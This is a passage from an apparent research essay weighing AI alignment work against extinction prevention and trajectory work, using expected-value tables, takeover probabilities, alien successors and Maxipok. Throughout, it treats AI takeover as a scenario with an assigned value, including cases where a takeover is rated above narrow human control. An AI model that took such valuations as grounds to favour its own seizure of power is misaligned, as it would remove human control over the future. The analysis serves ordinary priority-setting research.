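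| Raise the value of flawed alignment | 0.00588 | 0.00588 |
| Move probability from flawed alignment to a near-best future | 0.00882 | 0.00882 |

Changing the value of a takeover from 0 to 0.10 cuts the worth of alignment work by almost half and raises the worth of extinction prevention by 12%, which reverses their order. The trajectory rows don't change.

Making a takeover one point better gains almost as much as making it one point less likely. The improvement gains one point in every world where a takeover happens, which is about a fifth of worlds. Prevention changes the outcome in only one world in a hundred, but gains about a fifth of the scale there. Per point, improving takeovers gains more whenever *t* is larger than W − v. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely and expects little of human-run futures should therefore be quite interested in what the AI would do afterwards, if there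 is any practical way to influence it.

One project can also change several rows. Forethought suggests that developers give AI goals that would lead a superintelligence to still produce a good future if it disempowered us, and to guide us well if it didn't. If this work raised the values of takeover and flawed alignment by half a point each, it would gain 0.00098 + 0.00294 = 0.00392, nearly twice as much as a full point of alignment gains when *v* is 0.

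Some points may be harder to gain than others. Raising the value of flawed alignment from 0.10 to 0.11 makes the most likely kind of future 10% better, but nobody knows whether that is easier than cutting the risk of takeover from 20% to 19%.

### Points and shares of a problem

Comparing problems by single percentage points can mislead when the problems differ greatly in size. A one-point reduction halves the 2% risk of non-AI extinction but cuts the 20% risk of takeover by only a twentieth, and the comparison treats these as equivalent. The risk of non-AI extinction also can't be reduced by more than two points.

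Suppose instead that each kind of work could remove its whole problem. If a takeover is worth nothing, eliminating non-AI extinction gains 0.02 × 0.165 = 0.0033, while eliminating takeover gains 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.206 = 0.0404, about 12 times as much. If a takeover is worth 0.10, the gains are 0.0037 and 0.0208, so eliminating takeover gains 5.6 times as much, even though alignment is behind by a factor of 1.8 per point. Removing 1% of each problem gives the same ratios, since every gain is a hundredth as large.

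Forethought prefers to compare proportional reductions. On that measure, closing 1% of the gap between flawed alignment and the best feasible future raises the value of flawed alignment from 0.10 to 0.109, which gives an overall gain of 0.0053. That is 13 times the gain from removing 1% of the takeover risk (with *v* at 0) and 160 times the gain from removing 1% of the extinction risk.

The right measure depends on what a funder knows. A funder who has an estimate of what each project would do should use percentage points. A grant that lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% gains a tenth of 0.00165, because it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point. It also removes a twentieth of the risk, but that doesn't change the gain. Comparing projects as if each solved an equal share of its problem would ignore the funder's estimates.

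Shares are more useful to someone comparing whole fields without such estimates. In many fields, similar effort can reasonably be expected to remove similar shares of a risk. For instance, a filter that stops half of all airborne infections prevents more infections when there are more to stop. But this is only a starting assumption, since engineers may know how to build the filter while alignment researchers may not know which of their methods will work on a superintelligence.

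One could also assume that equal effort multiplies the odds of each disaster by the same factor. Cutting the odds by 10% lowers a 2% risk by about 0.2 points and a 20% risk by about 1.6 points. For risks this small, this gives a result close to comparing shares.

### The switching points

Setting the gains from alignment and extinction prevention equal shows how valuable a takeover must be before their order changes. Per point, the two are equal when

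v / W = (t − x) / (1 + t − x)

and for the removal of the whole problem they are equal when

v / W = (t − x) / t

In the example, *t* − *x* is 0.18. Per point, alignment falls behind extinction prevention once a takeover is worth 15% of a human-run future, or about 0.03 on the scale. If each kind of work removes its whole problem, alignment stays ahead until a takeover is worth 90% of a human-run future, or about 0.19. If both cut the odds equally, the switching point is about 0.18.

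Two people could agree that a takeover is worth 0.10 and still disagree about which work ranks higher, because one is thinking in points and the other in shares. This may explain some disputes that appear to be about the value of AI civilisations.

The switching points also depend on how likely a takeover is. The next table keeps the probability of non-AI extinction at 2%.

| Probability of takeover | Value of takeover, as a share of W, at which the order changes per point | The same for removing each whole problem |
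|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 60% |
| 10% | 7% | 80% |
| 20% | 15% | 90% |
| 50% | 32% | 96% |
| 90% | 47% | 98% |

The shares in the middle column rise because extinction prevention, such as a pandemic project, does less good if AI will probably seize the worlds it saves. Even so, the per-point share never reaches one half, so anyone who values a takeover more than half as much as a human-run future should prefer a point of extinction prevention, however likely they think a takeover is.

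Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, a range that includes the 15% mark. At his central figure of about a sixth, the two kinds of work are almost exactly tied. With the 25% probability he gave for an autonomous coup by AI systems, the mark moves to about 19%, and alignment is slightly ahead at a sixth. On these numbers, neither kind of work is clearly worth more per point, so the choice depends on how many points each project would deliver. If whole problems are compared instead, alignment is far ahead throughout his range.

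Someone who is unsure about *v* should use its average, because every gain is linear in *v*. For example, if someone thinks a takeover is equally likely to be worth −0.10 or 0.10, a point of alignment gains 0.00300 in the first case and 0.00104 in the second. The average is 0.00202, the same as if a takeover were certain to be worth 0. Uncertainty about *v* is therefore not in itself a reason to favour or avoid alignment work.

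### Why the takeover's value matters only relative to human control

Alignment work gains W − v, so its value falls by only a sixth if a takeover is worth a sixth as much as human control. In the example, that takeover would be worth 0.034, and a point of alignment would gain 0.00168 instead of 0.00202.

In this example, valuing a takeover at 0.03 instead of zero reduces the value of preventing it by 15%. The reduction would be only about 3% for someone who, like Soares, expects aligned superintelligence to lead to nearly the best possible future.

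*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that *v* roughly equals W for total utilitarians. If the two are equal, alignment gains nothing. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would then gain 0.00206, more than at any lower value of *v*, because a world saved from a pandemic would have a future worth 0.206 whoever ended up running it.

Both kinds of survival work are worth less if flawed states are assigned lower values. If flawed alignment is worth 0.02 instead of 0.10 and a takeover is worth nothing, the value of a point of extinction prevention falls from 0.00165 to 0.00117, and the value of a point of alignment falls from 0.00202 to 0.00143. Both fall by 29%, so their order stays the same.

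But if a takeover has some value that stays fixed while the other values fall, alignment loses more than extinction prevention does. With *v* fixed at 0.03, alignment starts slightly ahead, at 0.00173 per point against 0.00171 for extinction prevention. When the value of flawed alignment drops to 0.02, alignment is worth 0.00114 per point and extinction prevention 0.00123. A funder who becomes more pessimistic about human institutions could therefore change their ranking without changing their mind about AI. They should first check whether the same argument also lowers the value of a takeover. An argument that very few possible futures are good probably does, but an argument that parliaments make bad decisions may not.

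Giving a takeover a negative value makes alignment work worth more and extinction prevention worth less. If a takeover is worth −0.10, a point of alignment gains 0.00300, almost 50% more than when a takeover is worth nothing. A point of extinction prevention gains only 0.00145, because each world saved from a pandemic has a one-in-five chance of an outcome worse than extinction. If a takeover were worth less than about −0.83, V would be negative, and preventing non-AI extinction would do harm by this calculation.

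That threshold is much less extreme for people who think a takeover is likely. At a probability of 50%, V turns negative once a takeover is worth less than −0.21. If the expected value of a takeover is negative, as Wei Dai believes, alignment becomes a higher priority, but preventing extinction is a mistake only if that value is well below zero or a takeover is very likely.

### Varying the other inputs

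The next table changes one part of the example at a time and shows the gain from a point of each kind of work. A takeover is worth zero unless the row gives another value. The low and high values for the two flawed states come from the ranges given earlier.

| Change to the example | W | Lower the probability of extinction | Lower the probability of takeover | Raise the value of flawed alignment | Raise the value of takeover |
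|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.00165 | 0.00202 | 0.00588 | 0.00196 |
| Takeover worth −0.10 | 0.206 | 0.00145 | 0.00300 | 0.00588 | 0.00196 |
| Takeover worth the same as W | 0.206 | 0.00206 | 0 | 0.00588 | 0.00196 |
| Narrow control worth −0.05 | 0.194 | 0.00155 | 0.00190 | 0.00588 | 0.00196 |
| Narrow control worth 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.00210 | 0.00257 | 0.00588 | 0.00196 |
| Flawed alignment worth 0 | 0.131 | 0.00105 | 0.00129 | 0.00588 | 0.00196 |
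| Flawed alignment worth 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.00405 | 0.00496 | 0.00588 | 0.00196 |
| Near-best future 2% likely, flawed alignment 68% | 0.116 | 0.00093 | 0.00114 | 0.00666 | 0.00196 |
| Takeover 50% likely | 0.206 | 0.00103 | 0.00202 | 0.00368 | 0.00490 |
| Non-AI extinction 10% likely | 0.206 | 0.00165 | 0.00186 | 0.00540 | 0.00180 |
| Running example (takeover worth 0.01) | 0.100 | 0.00083 | 0.00088 | 0.00550 | 0.00180 |

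The value of flawed alignment affects the worth of survival work far more than the value of narrow control does, because flawed alignment is six times as likely in the example. Raising the value of flawed alignment from 0 to 0.5 almost quadruples the worth of both kinds of survival work. The 10% chance of a near-best future supplies 0.100 of the 0.165 that human-run futures contribute, so it accounts for about 60% of the reason to prevent extinction. Lowering that chance to 2% cuts the estimated worth of survival work by 44%.

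Raising the probability of takeover to 50% does not change the value of reducing it by one percentage point, so a project that removes a fixed number of points is worth the same as before. But it makes the whole problem two and a half times as large, so a project that removes a fixed share of the risk becomes more valuable. People who argue for alignment by pointing to a high probability of takeover are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that effort removes a fixed share of the risk.

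In every row, raising the value of flawed alignment by a point gains more than a point of either kind of survival work. But with *v* at 0, alignment work would gain more if W exceeded the probability of flawed alignment, which is 60% here. That could be the case for someone like Soares, who expects aligned superintelligence to lead almost automatically to a wonderful future. Such a person would think flawed alignment unlikely and of little concern, and would have good reason to put alignment first.

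### Where averted takeovers go

In the calculations so far, an averted AI takeover leads to an average human-run future. That may be too generous, because people may still be able to seize power by the same means. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, some of the dynamics that could allow misaligned AI to seize power could also allow the humans controlling AI to do so.

The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* names two main drivers of power concentration: AI could replace human labour, and runaway AI research could give one group a decisive lead. The post assumes that AI more or less does what its operators want, which it calls a tall ask. Both drivers remain under that assumption, so solving alignment in this sense wouldn't by itself stop a small group from taking control.

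We can allow for this by replacing W in the alignment formula with the average value of the futures that result when a takeover is averted. The table shows the gain from a point of alignment for several possibilities. "Broad control" means a mix of flawed alignment and near-best futures in their usual proportions, with an average value of 0.229.

| What averted takeovers become | Average value | Gain if v = 0 | Gain if v = 0.10 |
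|---|---|---|---|
| All human-run states in proportion | 0.206 | 0.00202 | 0.00104 |
| Half narrow control, half broad control | 0.139 | 0.00137 | 0.00039 |
| All flawed alignment | 0.100 | 0.00098 | 0 |
| All narrow control | 0.050 | 0.00049 | −0.00049 |

If every averted takeover led to narrow human control, a point of alignment would lose about three quarters of its worth with *v* at 0. With *v* at 0.10 it would do harm, because the AI would have produced a better future than the human ruler. It would also do harm under any other values that rank AI takeover above narrow human control, which is the ranking Davidson leans towards.

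Even when a takeover is worth nothing, a point of alignment is worth less than a point of extinction prevention once more than about a third of averted takeovers become narrow control. With *v* at 0.10, alignment does harm once that share passes 72%. But if a takeover is worth nothing, removing all takeover risk still gains 0.0098 in the worst case, three times as much as removing all non-AI extinction risk.

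Alignment could also make narrow control more likely in worlds where no AI would have taken over. A would-be dictator needs AI systems that obey, and an unreliable system might act against its owner or refuse to help. *The Alignment Trap* raises this worry by asking who will end up with the control that safety work makes possible.

If each point of takeover averted also moved a point of probability from broad control to narrow control, the loss would be 0.01 × 0.98 × (0.229 − 0.05) = 0.00175, and the net gain from alignment would fall from 0.00202 to 0.00027. One commenter on *The Alignment Trap* accepted that the trade-off is real, but still thought it good on balance for people to have more control over AI, and disagreed that alignment research should be kept private. Another reply was that an AI will probably hold control in the end. If so, some averted takeovers are only postponed, and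 an alignment project gains nothing from those.

Forethought argues that worlds that come close to catastrophe are probably badly run in other ways too, which is another, more general reason to expect a worse future than average after an averted takeover. A world that needed luck to keep control of its AI might struggle to stop a coup or make good decisions about space.

These considerations reduce the value of some alignment projects more than others. Research that makes AI obey whoever gives the orders helps a usurper as much as a parliament. If the research also makes AI refuse to assist a coup, more of the averted takeovers would lead to broad control. By the same arithmetic, moving one point of probability from narrow to broad control gains 0.00175, slightly more than the gain from preventing one point of extinction risk when a takeover is worth nothing. Someone who funds alignment might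 therefore also want to fund protection against coups, and the two grants together could be worth much more than the alignment grant alone.

### An earlier calculation

In *All of Joshc's Comments + Replies*, Joshc defended an earlier calculation of this kind from the post *P(utopia) is more important than p(doom)*. The calculation has three outcomes. Doom is worth nothing. In the middle outcome, a superintelligence with normal human values settles the galaxies with ten billion happy people per star. In utopia, the AI uses every joule of energy to produce good experiences. In a comment later marked as no longer endorsed, Joshc put the value of utopia at at least about 10^15 times that of the middle outcome.

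With values this far apart, the middle outcome adds almost nothing to expected value. Suppose, to match the example above, that doom has a probability of 20%, the middle outcome 70% and utopia 10%. If probability taken from doom is split between the other two outcomes in proportion to their current probabilities, reducing doom by one percentage point adds 0.00125 to expected value, all of it from the one-in-eight chance that utopia follows. Moving one percentage point from the middle outcome to utopia adds 0.01, eight times as much. The corresponding ratio in the example above is only about four, mainly because flawed alignment and narrow control still have some value there.

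Larks, another forum user, objected that ten billion people per star is fewer than forecasters expect a single planet to support, even without help from superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the number, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because the middle outcome would have to be more than ten trillion times better than Joshc estimated to contribute even a tenth as much as utopia.

Larks also thought that many people would dislike Joshc's utopia, a universe of contented brains without love, friendship or meaningful challenges. This objection is much more damaging. If someone values the galaxies full of ordinary happy people half as much as utopia, reducing the chance of doom by one percentage point gains 0.0056, while moving one percentage point to utopia gains 0.0050. This change in moral view alone puts preventing doom slightly ahead.

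A commenter called Mau questioned the all-or-nothing structure of the calculation. An AI might divide resources among several moral views, giving half the universe to utilitarian aims and the rest to other things. Utilitarians would consider that about half as good as utopia. Mau thought such an AI far more likely than a purely utilitarian one, partly because developers face pressure to accommodate people who disagree with them.

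Joshc accepted this and wrote that the original framework was wrong. The revised version has two quantities to improve, the probability of misalignment and the expected representation of utilitarianism in the AI's values if alignment succeeds. It matches the formula for V if a takeover is worth nothing and utilitarian representation replaces W. If the probability of misalignment is 20% and expected representation is 0.206, reducing the probability of misalignment by one percentage point gains 0.00206, while increasing representation by one point gains 0.008. The revision still favors work on better futures but no longer assumes a utopia worth a thousand trillion times as much as everything else. It still doesn't separate non-AI extinction from takeover, so it can't rank pandemic work against alignment.

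Mau added that a share of the seats isn't the same as a share of the value. If everyone else in the parliament wants only modest things, utilitarians with 5% of the seats might get more than half of what they want, because the others have little use for distant galaxies. Taking half as a round figure, the first five percentage points of seats would add an average of 0.10 each to the value utilitarians get, and the remaining 95 would add about 0.005 each. Ensuring that some compromise happens would then be much more valuable than winning utilitarians a larger part of it.

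## Two corrections to the value of survival

The calculations so far give non-AI extinction a value of 0 and assume that a world saved from disaster has the same prospects as any other. Both assumptions probably overstate the value of survival work. If humans die out, other intelligent beings may use the stars we would have used. And a world that needs saving may be worse than average in other ways.

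### Who might take our place

Successors could come from Earth or from elsewhere. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which may be long enough for another species to develop high intelligence and a culture that accumulates knowledge. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that nonhuman life would build a civilisation if humans alone died out. They also think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. If these two chances are independent, there is at least a 75% chance that another civilisation would take our place.

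Greaves and MacAskill earlier called the chances of humanity re-evolving minuscule. That is hard to dispute if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, but a reader objected that they overlooked other intelligent, conscious species that might evolve on Earth.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that they would. In Tremlett's symposium, he said it was reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces human-like technological culture, whereas it has produced eyes and flight several times. If so, a pandemic that killed everyone would probably end intelligent life on Earth permanently. A commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same* was also unsure whether intelligent life would have time to evolve again after a major extinction event, since a brighter sun will make Earth much less habitable in roughly 500 million years. The new species might also lack the accessible fossil fuels to industrialise.

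The value of preventing an extinction event depends a lot on which other species it would kill. Harling (2020) points out in *X-risks to all life v. to humans* that harm to other species changes the chance that intelligence evolves again. A virus that kills only humans leaves chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours only millions of years ago. An asteroid that kills every large mammal leaves only species that would need much more evolution to become intelligent, so preventing it is worth more than preventing an equally likely virus.

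The delay itself may matter less. By Bostrom's estimate, described earlier, a delay of 10 million years reduces the future's value by less than one percentage point. At that rate, a 200-million-year wait for successors to appear would reduce it by less than a fifth.

### What aliens do to the value of our future

MacAskill and Trammell give a formula for how aliens change F, the value of the future given survival. Let *f* be the expected value of our future and *f\** the value of the best feasible one, both calculated as if there were no aliens, so that F = *f* / *f\**. Let *A* be the fraction of our resources that aliens would use if we never existed. Forethought's supplement assumes that the two civilisations would split the contested resources evenly and use them equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources. By taking half of the contested resources, we would deprive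 the aliens of *fA*/2 in value. Subtracting this loss from both of our futures gives

F = (f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)

If *f* is 0.10, *f\** is 1 and *A* is one half, F falls from 10% to 7.7%.

The formula seems to understate the effect, because it subtracts what the aliens lose to us but not what we lose to them. Suppose *A* is 1, so that aliens would use everything in our absence, and just as well. On average our existence would then add nothing, yet the formula still credits us with half of *f*. Subtracting both losses gives

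F = f(1 − A) / (f\* − f\*A/2 − fA/2)

This comes to 6.9% in the same example. The change in F is modest because aliens also reduce what the best feasible future would add. But the expected value our survival adds to the universe falls by half, from *f* to *f*(1 − *A*).

### Whether others would recover most of the loss

The best guess of Maxime Riché, who put the question to the symposium panel, is that if humanity never settles space, other civilisations will claim at least 84% of the resources we would have used. A more conservative model gives 64%. Neither figure includes the chance that another species from Earth would settle space.

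The estimates depend on which theory of rational decision we use. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for. A big enough universe may contain exact copies of us on distant planets who will make the same choices as we do, and Riché's 84% estimate includes the results of their choices as well as ours. Without the copies, the recovered share is at most 50% on the model behind the best guess and at most 1% on the conservative model.

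A simple example shows why the copies make such a difference. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely:

- In an empty universe, our civilisation has no copies. It would get one unit of resources, and nobody else would recover any of it.
- In a crowded universe, there are 20 identical versions of our civilisation. Each would get half a unit, and others would recover 90% of it.

If we count only our own civilisation, other civilisations recover 0.45 of every 1.5 units, or 30%. If we count every copy of ours, other civilisations recover 9 of every 11 units, or 82%. Counting every copy gives more weight to crowded universes because most copies live there.

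The value recovered also depends on how well other civilisations would use the resources, and Riché assumes they would do so about as well as we would. The argument is that we should expect humanity to be typical unless we have evidence that it is unusual. Competition between species, countries and companies may also push any civilisation that reaches space towards similar traits. Riché guesses that the others would produce 95–99% as much value per unit of resources, but uses a more cautious 90%. Multiplying that by 84% gives about 75%, so preventing extinction would be worth only about a quarter as much as it seemed.

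Tyler John, the grantmaker on the panel, found the claim about resources plausible if other civilisations are within reach. But he rejected the claim about values, because he thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones and he can influence humans but not aliens. Riché replied that the claim was about each civilisation's average value, not about how much anyone can change it.

MacAskill made the related objection that if people can make our civilisation much better or much worse, it seems arbitrary to say which version a typical alien civilisation would match. He thought we should compare our prospects with those of a civilisation drawn at random, and that we could reasonably conclude ours are quite a bit better or worse. He was otherwise sympathetic, and said alien replacement had long been one of his reasons for favouring trajectory work over preventing total extinction. He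 thought alien replacement would cut the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed.

The case for a large discount is therefore weaker than it looks from the 84% figure. Someone who rejects evidential decision theory, or thinks humans would do much better than most aliens, should use a smaller discount, but would still have to allow for successors from Earth.

### The chance that nobody from Earth reaches the stars

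In May 2026, replying to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will keep Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-run value of Earth's civilisation. The first estimate is so low because he expects that an AI that disempowered us would settle space itself, and that technologically capable life would evolve again if a pandemic killed us.

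Fourteen months earlier, in Tremlett's symposium, he had put the probability of a similar scenario at 1–5%. In that scenario, an event this century kills humans and most other mammals, technological intelligence never evolves again, and all life on Earth dies out within about a billion years. Another participant suggested that such an event would have to happen before we create self-sufficient AI, since that AI could outlast us.

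One reader asked whether MacAskill's lower figure accounted for mirror life. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. If they infected other animals and plants as well as humans, they might kill the species from which our successors would have evolved. Other technologies invented over the next 75 years could also make it much easier to destroy the world. An estimate that depends on re-evolution is therefore least reliable for disasters that kill many species.

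We also can't work out how much is at stake from the figures of 1% and 50% without estimating how much each event would change the future's value. MacAskill accepts that the 50% figure falls if it includes only events whose effects we can predict, though he doesn't think it falls far enough to change his conclusion. If it fell to 10%, and such an event typically changed the future's value by a tenth, the expected stakes would be 1% of that value, the same as for a 1% risk of losing everything. Mogensen also said in 2025 that his gut reaction was that extinction this century was at least as likely as lock-in, the point at which values or power become effectively permanent, though he hadn't thought about it much.

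### Why a takeover can be worse than extinction

If a pandemic killed all humans, another species could still settle the stars. An AI that took over and expanded would probably claim them first, and might also prevent another species from evolving on Earth. If the AI then did nothing worthwhile, the loss would include what our successors would have achieved as well as what we would have.

A takeover can therefore be worse than extinction even if the AI causes no suffering. But if the AI creates something of value, a takeover can still be better than a universe that nobody ever uses. Greenblatt thinks misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, because there may be aliens, but considerably better than leaving the resources of other galaxies unused forever.

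This fits his guesses, given earlier, that aliens would achieve 50–90% of the value of human control and a takeover would achieve 10–30%. If aliens have an even chance of settling our region, the expected value of extinction is 25–45% of the value of human control, which is higher than most of his range for takeover.

*Not all x-risk is the same* sorts existential risks by how far they reach. Some would kill all humans but leave other life on Earth, while an expanding AI has no such limit. The post estimates that preventing an unbounded AI catastrophe is three times as important, per unit of probability, as preventing other existential risks, though it describes its numbers as very uncertain. This factor would follow if successors recovered two thirds of the value after an ordinary extinction and none after an AI catastrophe.

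This also gives people a reason to care whether a misaligned AI spreads. One that destroyed humanity and then broke down, or never left Earth, would leave most of the universe to others. Riché argues that work to make such an outcome more likely if alignment fails could become competitive with other safety work, provided that successors would recover most of the value.

### The worked example with successors

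To include successors in the worked example, we can keep 0 for a universe that nobody ever uses and give non-AI extinction its own value. Let that value be half of V, the expected value of the future if no such extinction happens. This would be right if, for example, there were a 75% chance that somebody takes our place, and they would achieve two thirds as much as we would. V is a better basis than W, the average value of human-run futures, because our successors might lose control of their own AI too.

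The gain from preventing extinction is now only half of V. The value of alignment work stays the same, assuming our research doesn't survive to help anyone else.

| Change of one point | Extinction worth 0 | Extinction worth half of V |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of non-AI extinction, takeover worth 0 | 0.00165 | 0.00083 |
| Lower the probability of takeover, takeover worth 0 | 0.00202 | 0.00202 |
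| Lower the probability of non-AI extinction, takeover worth 0.10 | 0.00185 | 0.00093 |
| Lower the probability of takeover, takeover worth 0.10 | 0.00104 | 0.00104 |

If a takeover is worth 0.10, a point of alignment is now worth slightly more than a point of extinction prevention, whereas before it was worth much less. Alignment used to fall behind once a takeover was worth 15% of a human-run future. It now falls behind at about 54%, which is above Greenblatt's entire range of 10–30%. At his central figure of a sixth, the two were almost tied, but a point of alignment is now worth about twice as much as a point of extinction prevention.

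Trajectory work also becomes more valuable relative to extinction prevention. Raising the value of flawed alignment by a point still gains 0.00588. When a takeover is worth 0, this is now about seven times the gain from a point of extinction prevention, up from three and a half times.

These results depend on how well our successors would do. If we expect them to achieve only a tenth as much as we would, the original numbers should barely change. If we expect them to do better than us, we could conclude that human survival lowers the value of the long-run future. Suppose our own chance of a worthless takeover is 90%, while successors have a 50% chance of appearing and, if they do, only a 20% chance of such a takeover. Our future is then worth 0.021 and extinction is worth 0.083. This calculation leaves out eight billion deaths. It also assumes that another species would handle AI far better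 than we do, and there is little evidence for that.

### Which worlds need saving

The second correction concerns the worlds in which survival work succeeds. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) argues that averting a catastrophe is evidence about the kind of world we live in. If people prevent a nuclear war that would otherwise have happened, they live in a world where such a war was a serious possibility, perhaps because its inhabitants are prone to violence. The future they saved may then be worth less than the average future. Trammell reported that neither MacAskill nor Toby Ord had thought of this consideration, and that both thought it was a good point.

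Seven years later, Forethought's supplement gave a numerical version of the idea. It assumes that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If the world is well run, the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% and F is 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and F is 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and an F of 10%.

Now picture 1,000 such worlds. Of the 500 that are well run, 10 would suffer a catastrophe, and of the 500 that are badly run, 190 would. If a project prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world it saved is one of these 200, and the chance that it is badly run is 190 in 200, or 95%. Its expected F is

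0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth about a fifth of what the average F of 10% suggests. The drop is even larger compared with worlds that survive unaided, which have an average F of about 12% because fewer of them are badly run.

The fivefold cut assumes that the project removes the same share of the risk in both kinds of world. To lower the average risk by one percentage point, such a project has to remove 1.9 points in the badly run world and 0.1 in the well-run one. A project that removed one point in each would save both kinds of world equally often, and the average F of the saved worlds would be 10%. The selection effect is therefore strongest for work that reduces risk mainly in the most dangerous worlds, and that work also seems the most urgent.

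Saved worlds may also face more danger later, which the two-factor model leaves out. If the two risks in the example applied to every century, a well-run world would have a 90% chance of surviving the next five centuries, and a badly run one would have a 9% chance. MacAskill and Trammell add that F in the saved worlds could be negative, because dangerous worlds may also be the ones where people make threats or create vast amounts of suffering.

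They also argue in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computing. If the best algorithms could get a great deal, AI will become dangerous more quickly and takeover is more likely, but each unit of computing could also produce more value in a good future. Suppose algorithms are equally likely to be efficient or inefficient. In the efficient world, takeover risk is 30% and a good future is worth 0.15. In the inefficient world, the figures are 10% and 0.05. Three quarters of the takeovers that alignment work prevents would then be in the efficient world, so the average future saved is worth 0.125 instead of 0.10, the unweighted average.

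This works only if we measure both worlds on the same scale. If we measured each against its own best feasible future, the extra value would disappear. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument for a discount is stronger, because they doubt that efficiency is closely tied to both risk and value, but they call this debatable.

### Which kind of work loses more

The selection effect doesn't reduce the value of every survival project equally, because some dangers are much better evidence of a badly run world than others. A narrowly avoided nuclear war is strong evidence of one, while an asteroid heading for Earth is not evidence of one. An engineered pandemic probably falls in between, since one skilled attacker could endanger even a well-run world.

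Takeover could be likely because companies race and governments fail to stop them, which would be a bad sign for the rest of the future. But it could also be likely because alignment is technically very hard, even for careful people, and then there would be much less reason to expect a poor future if takeover were prevented. The argument from algorithmic efficiency also favours alignment work, but not pandemic prevention.

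If human-run futures get worse but a takeover keeps its value, alignment loses more value than extinction prevention, even when the same discount applies to both. Suppose human-run futures are worth 30% less than average in the worlds that either kind of work saves, the chance of takeover stays at 20%, a takeover is worth 0.03, and extinction is worth nothing. Alignment then loses about 35% of its value per point, and extinction prevention loses about 29%.

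Successors reverse this, because aliens or a new species would not inherit our bad institutions, so extinction keeps the value it had before the discount. If extinction is worth half of the original V, the discount cuts the value of extinction prevention by about 58%, to 0.00036 per point, compared with 0.00112 for alignment. If human-run futures in the saved worlds were worth less than about half the usual amount, preventing extinction would be harmful under this calculation.

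That result depends heavily on assuming that our successors would be no worse than an average civilisation, while the human world we save is well below average. Anyone who applies both corrections should at least ask whether the successors would have problems of their own. The selection effect applies less to trajectory work, because MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to think that worlds where people succeed in improving the future are unusually likely to end in catastrophe.

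## When avoiding catastrophe is a good enough guide

If almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best, the values assigned to takeover, narrow human control and flawed alignment would matter much less. A funder could then ignore most of the listed states and follow Maxipok, Bostrom's rule to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

### Splitting an action's worth

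The split between existential and trajectory impact comes from comparing an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone wastes the time or money they control. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Px and Kx are these quantities if someone takes the action, and Pb and Kb are the same quantities under the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action gains

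Px × Kx − Pb × Kb = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The existential impact, (Px − Pb) × Kb, is the increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value the future would have had anyway. The trajectory impact, Px × (Kx − Kb), is the increase in that value multiplied by the new chance of avoiding catastrophe.

If a catastrophe such as an AI takeover has an expected value of its own, C, the full gain is

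(Px − Pb) × (Kb − Cb) + Px × (Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px) × (Cx − Cb)

The gain from preventing a catastrophe is now only the difference between K and C. The extra term, (1 − Px) × (Cx − Cb), is the chance that a catastrophe still happens multiplied by how much better its outcome would be. Giving AI systems better goals in case they seize power would increase this term.

For example, suppose takeover is the only possible catastrophe. It has a 20% chance of happening and a value of 0.03, while human-run futures are worth 0.206 on average. A project lowers the chance of takeover to 19%, raises the value of human-run futures to 0.210 and raises the value of takeover to 0.05. The project gains 0.00176 from preventing takeovers, 0.00324 from better human-run futures and 0.0038 from better outcomes after takeover. A strict follower of Maxipok would count only the 0.00176, a fifth of the total.

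### The world-government case

Focusing only on avoiding catastrophe can also lead people to do harm. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. Governments could cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0% by forming a strong world government. But this would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable from then on.

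If the future without a world government is worth 1 when we survive, its expected value is 0.99, compared with 0.95 with the world government. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so forming the government lowers expected value by 0.04, yet Maxipok recommends it. The government would be worth forming if it made the future less than 1% worse, or if the risk it removed were greater than 5%. If other civilisations would recover half of the loss after an extinction, the government would do more harm than good if it made the future more than 0.5% worse.

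The example depends on how the 5% loss comes about. Suppose the world government leaves most futures as good as before, but has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. The expected value is still 0.95. But the tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so the total risk has risen from 1% to 5%, and following Maxipok correctly leads to rejecting the government. The rule goes wrong only if surviving futures can be slightly worse than they might have been.

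### What Maxipok needs

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that possible futures fall into two clusters, with little probability in between. Futures in one cluster are worth about zero, and those in the other are all worth about the same high amount. If Dichotomy is true, nothing we do can move an outcome outside the two clusters.

Maxipok follows if we also assume that we can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and that differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two clusters. Almost all the good anyone could do would then come from existential impact. In the most important decisions, an action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

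Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thought it would be less useful if many equally plausible futures varied continuously in value. He might not have accepted anything as strict as Dichotomy.

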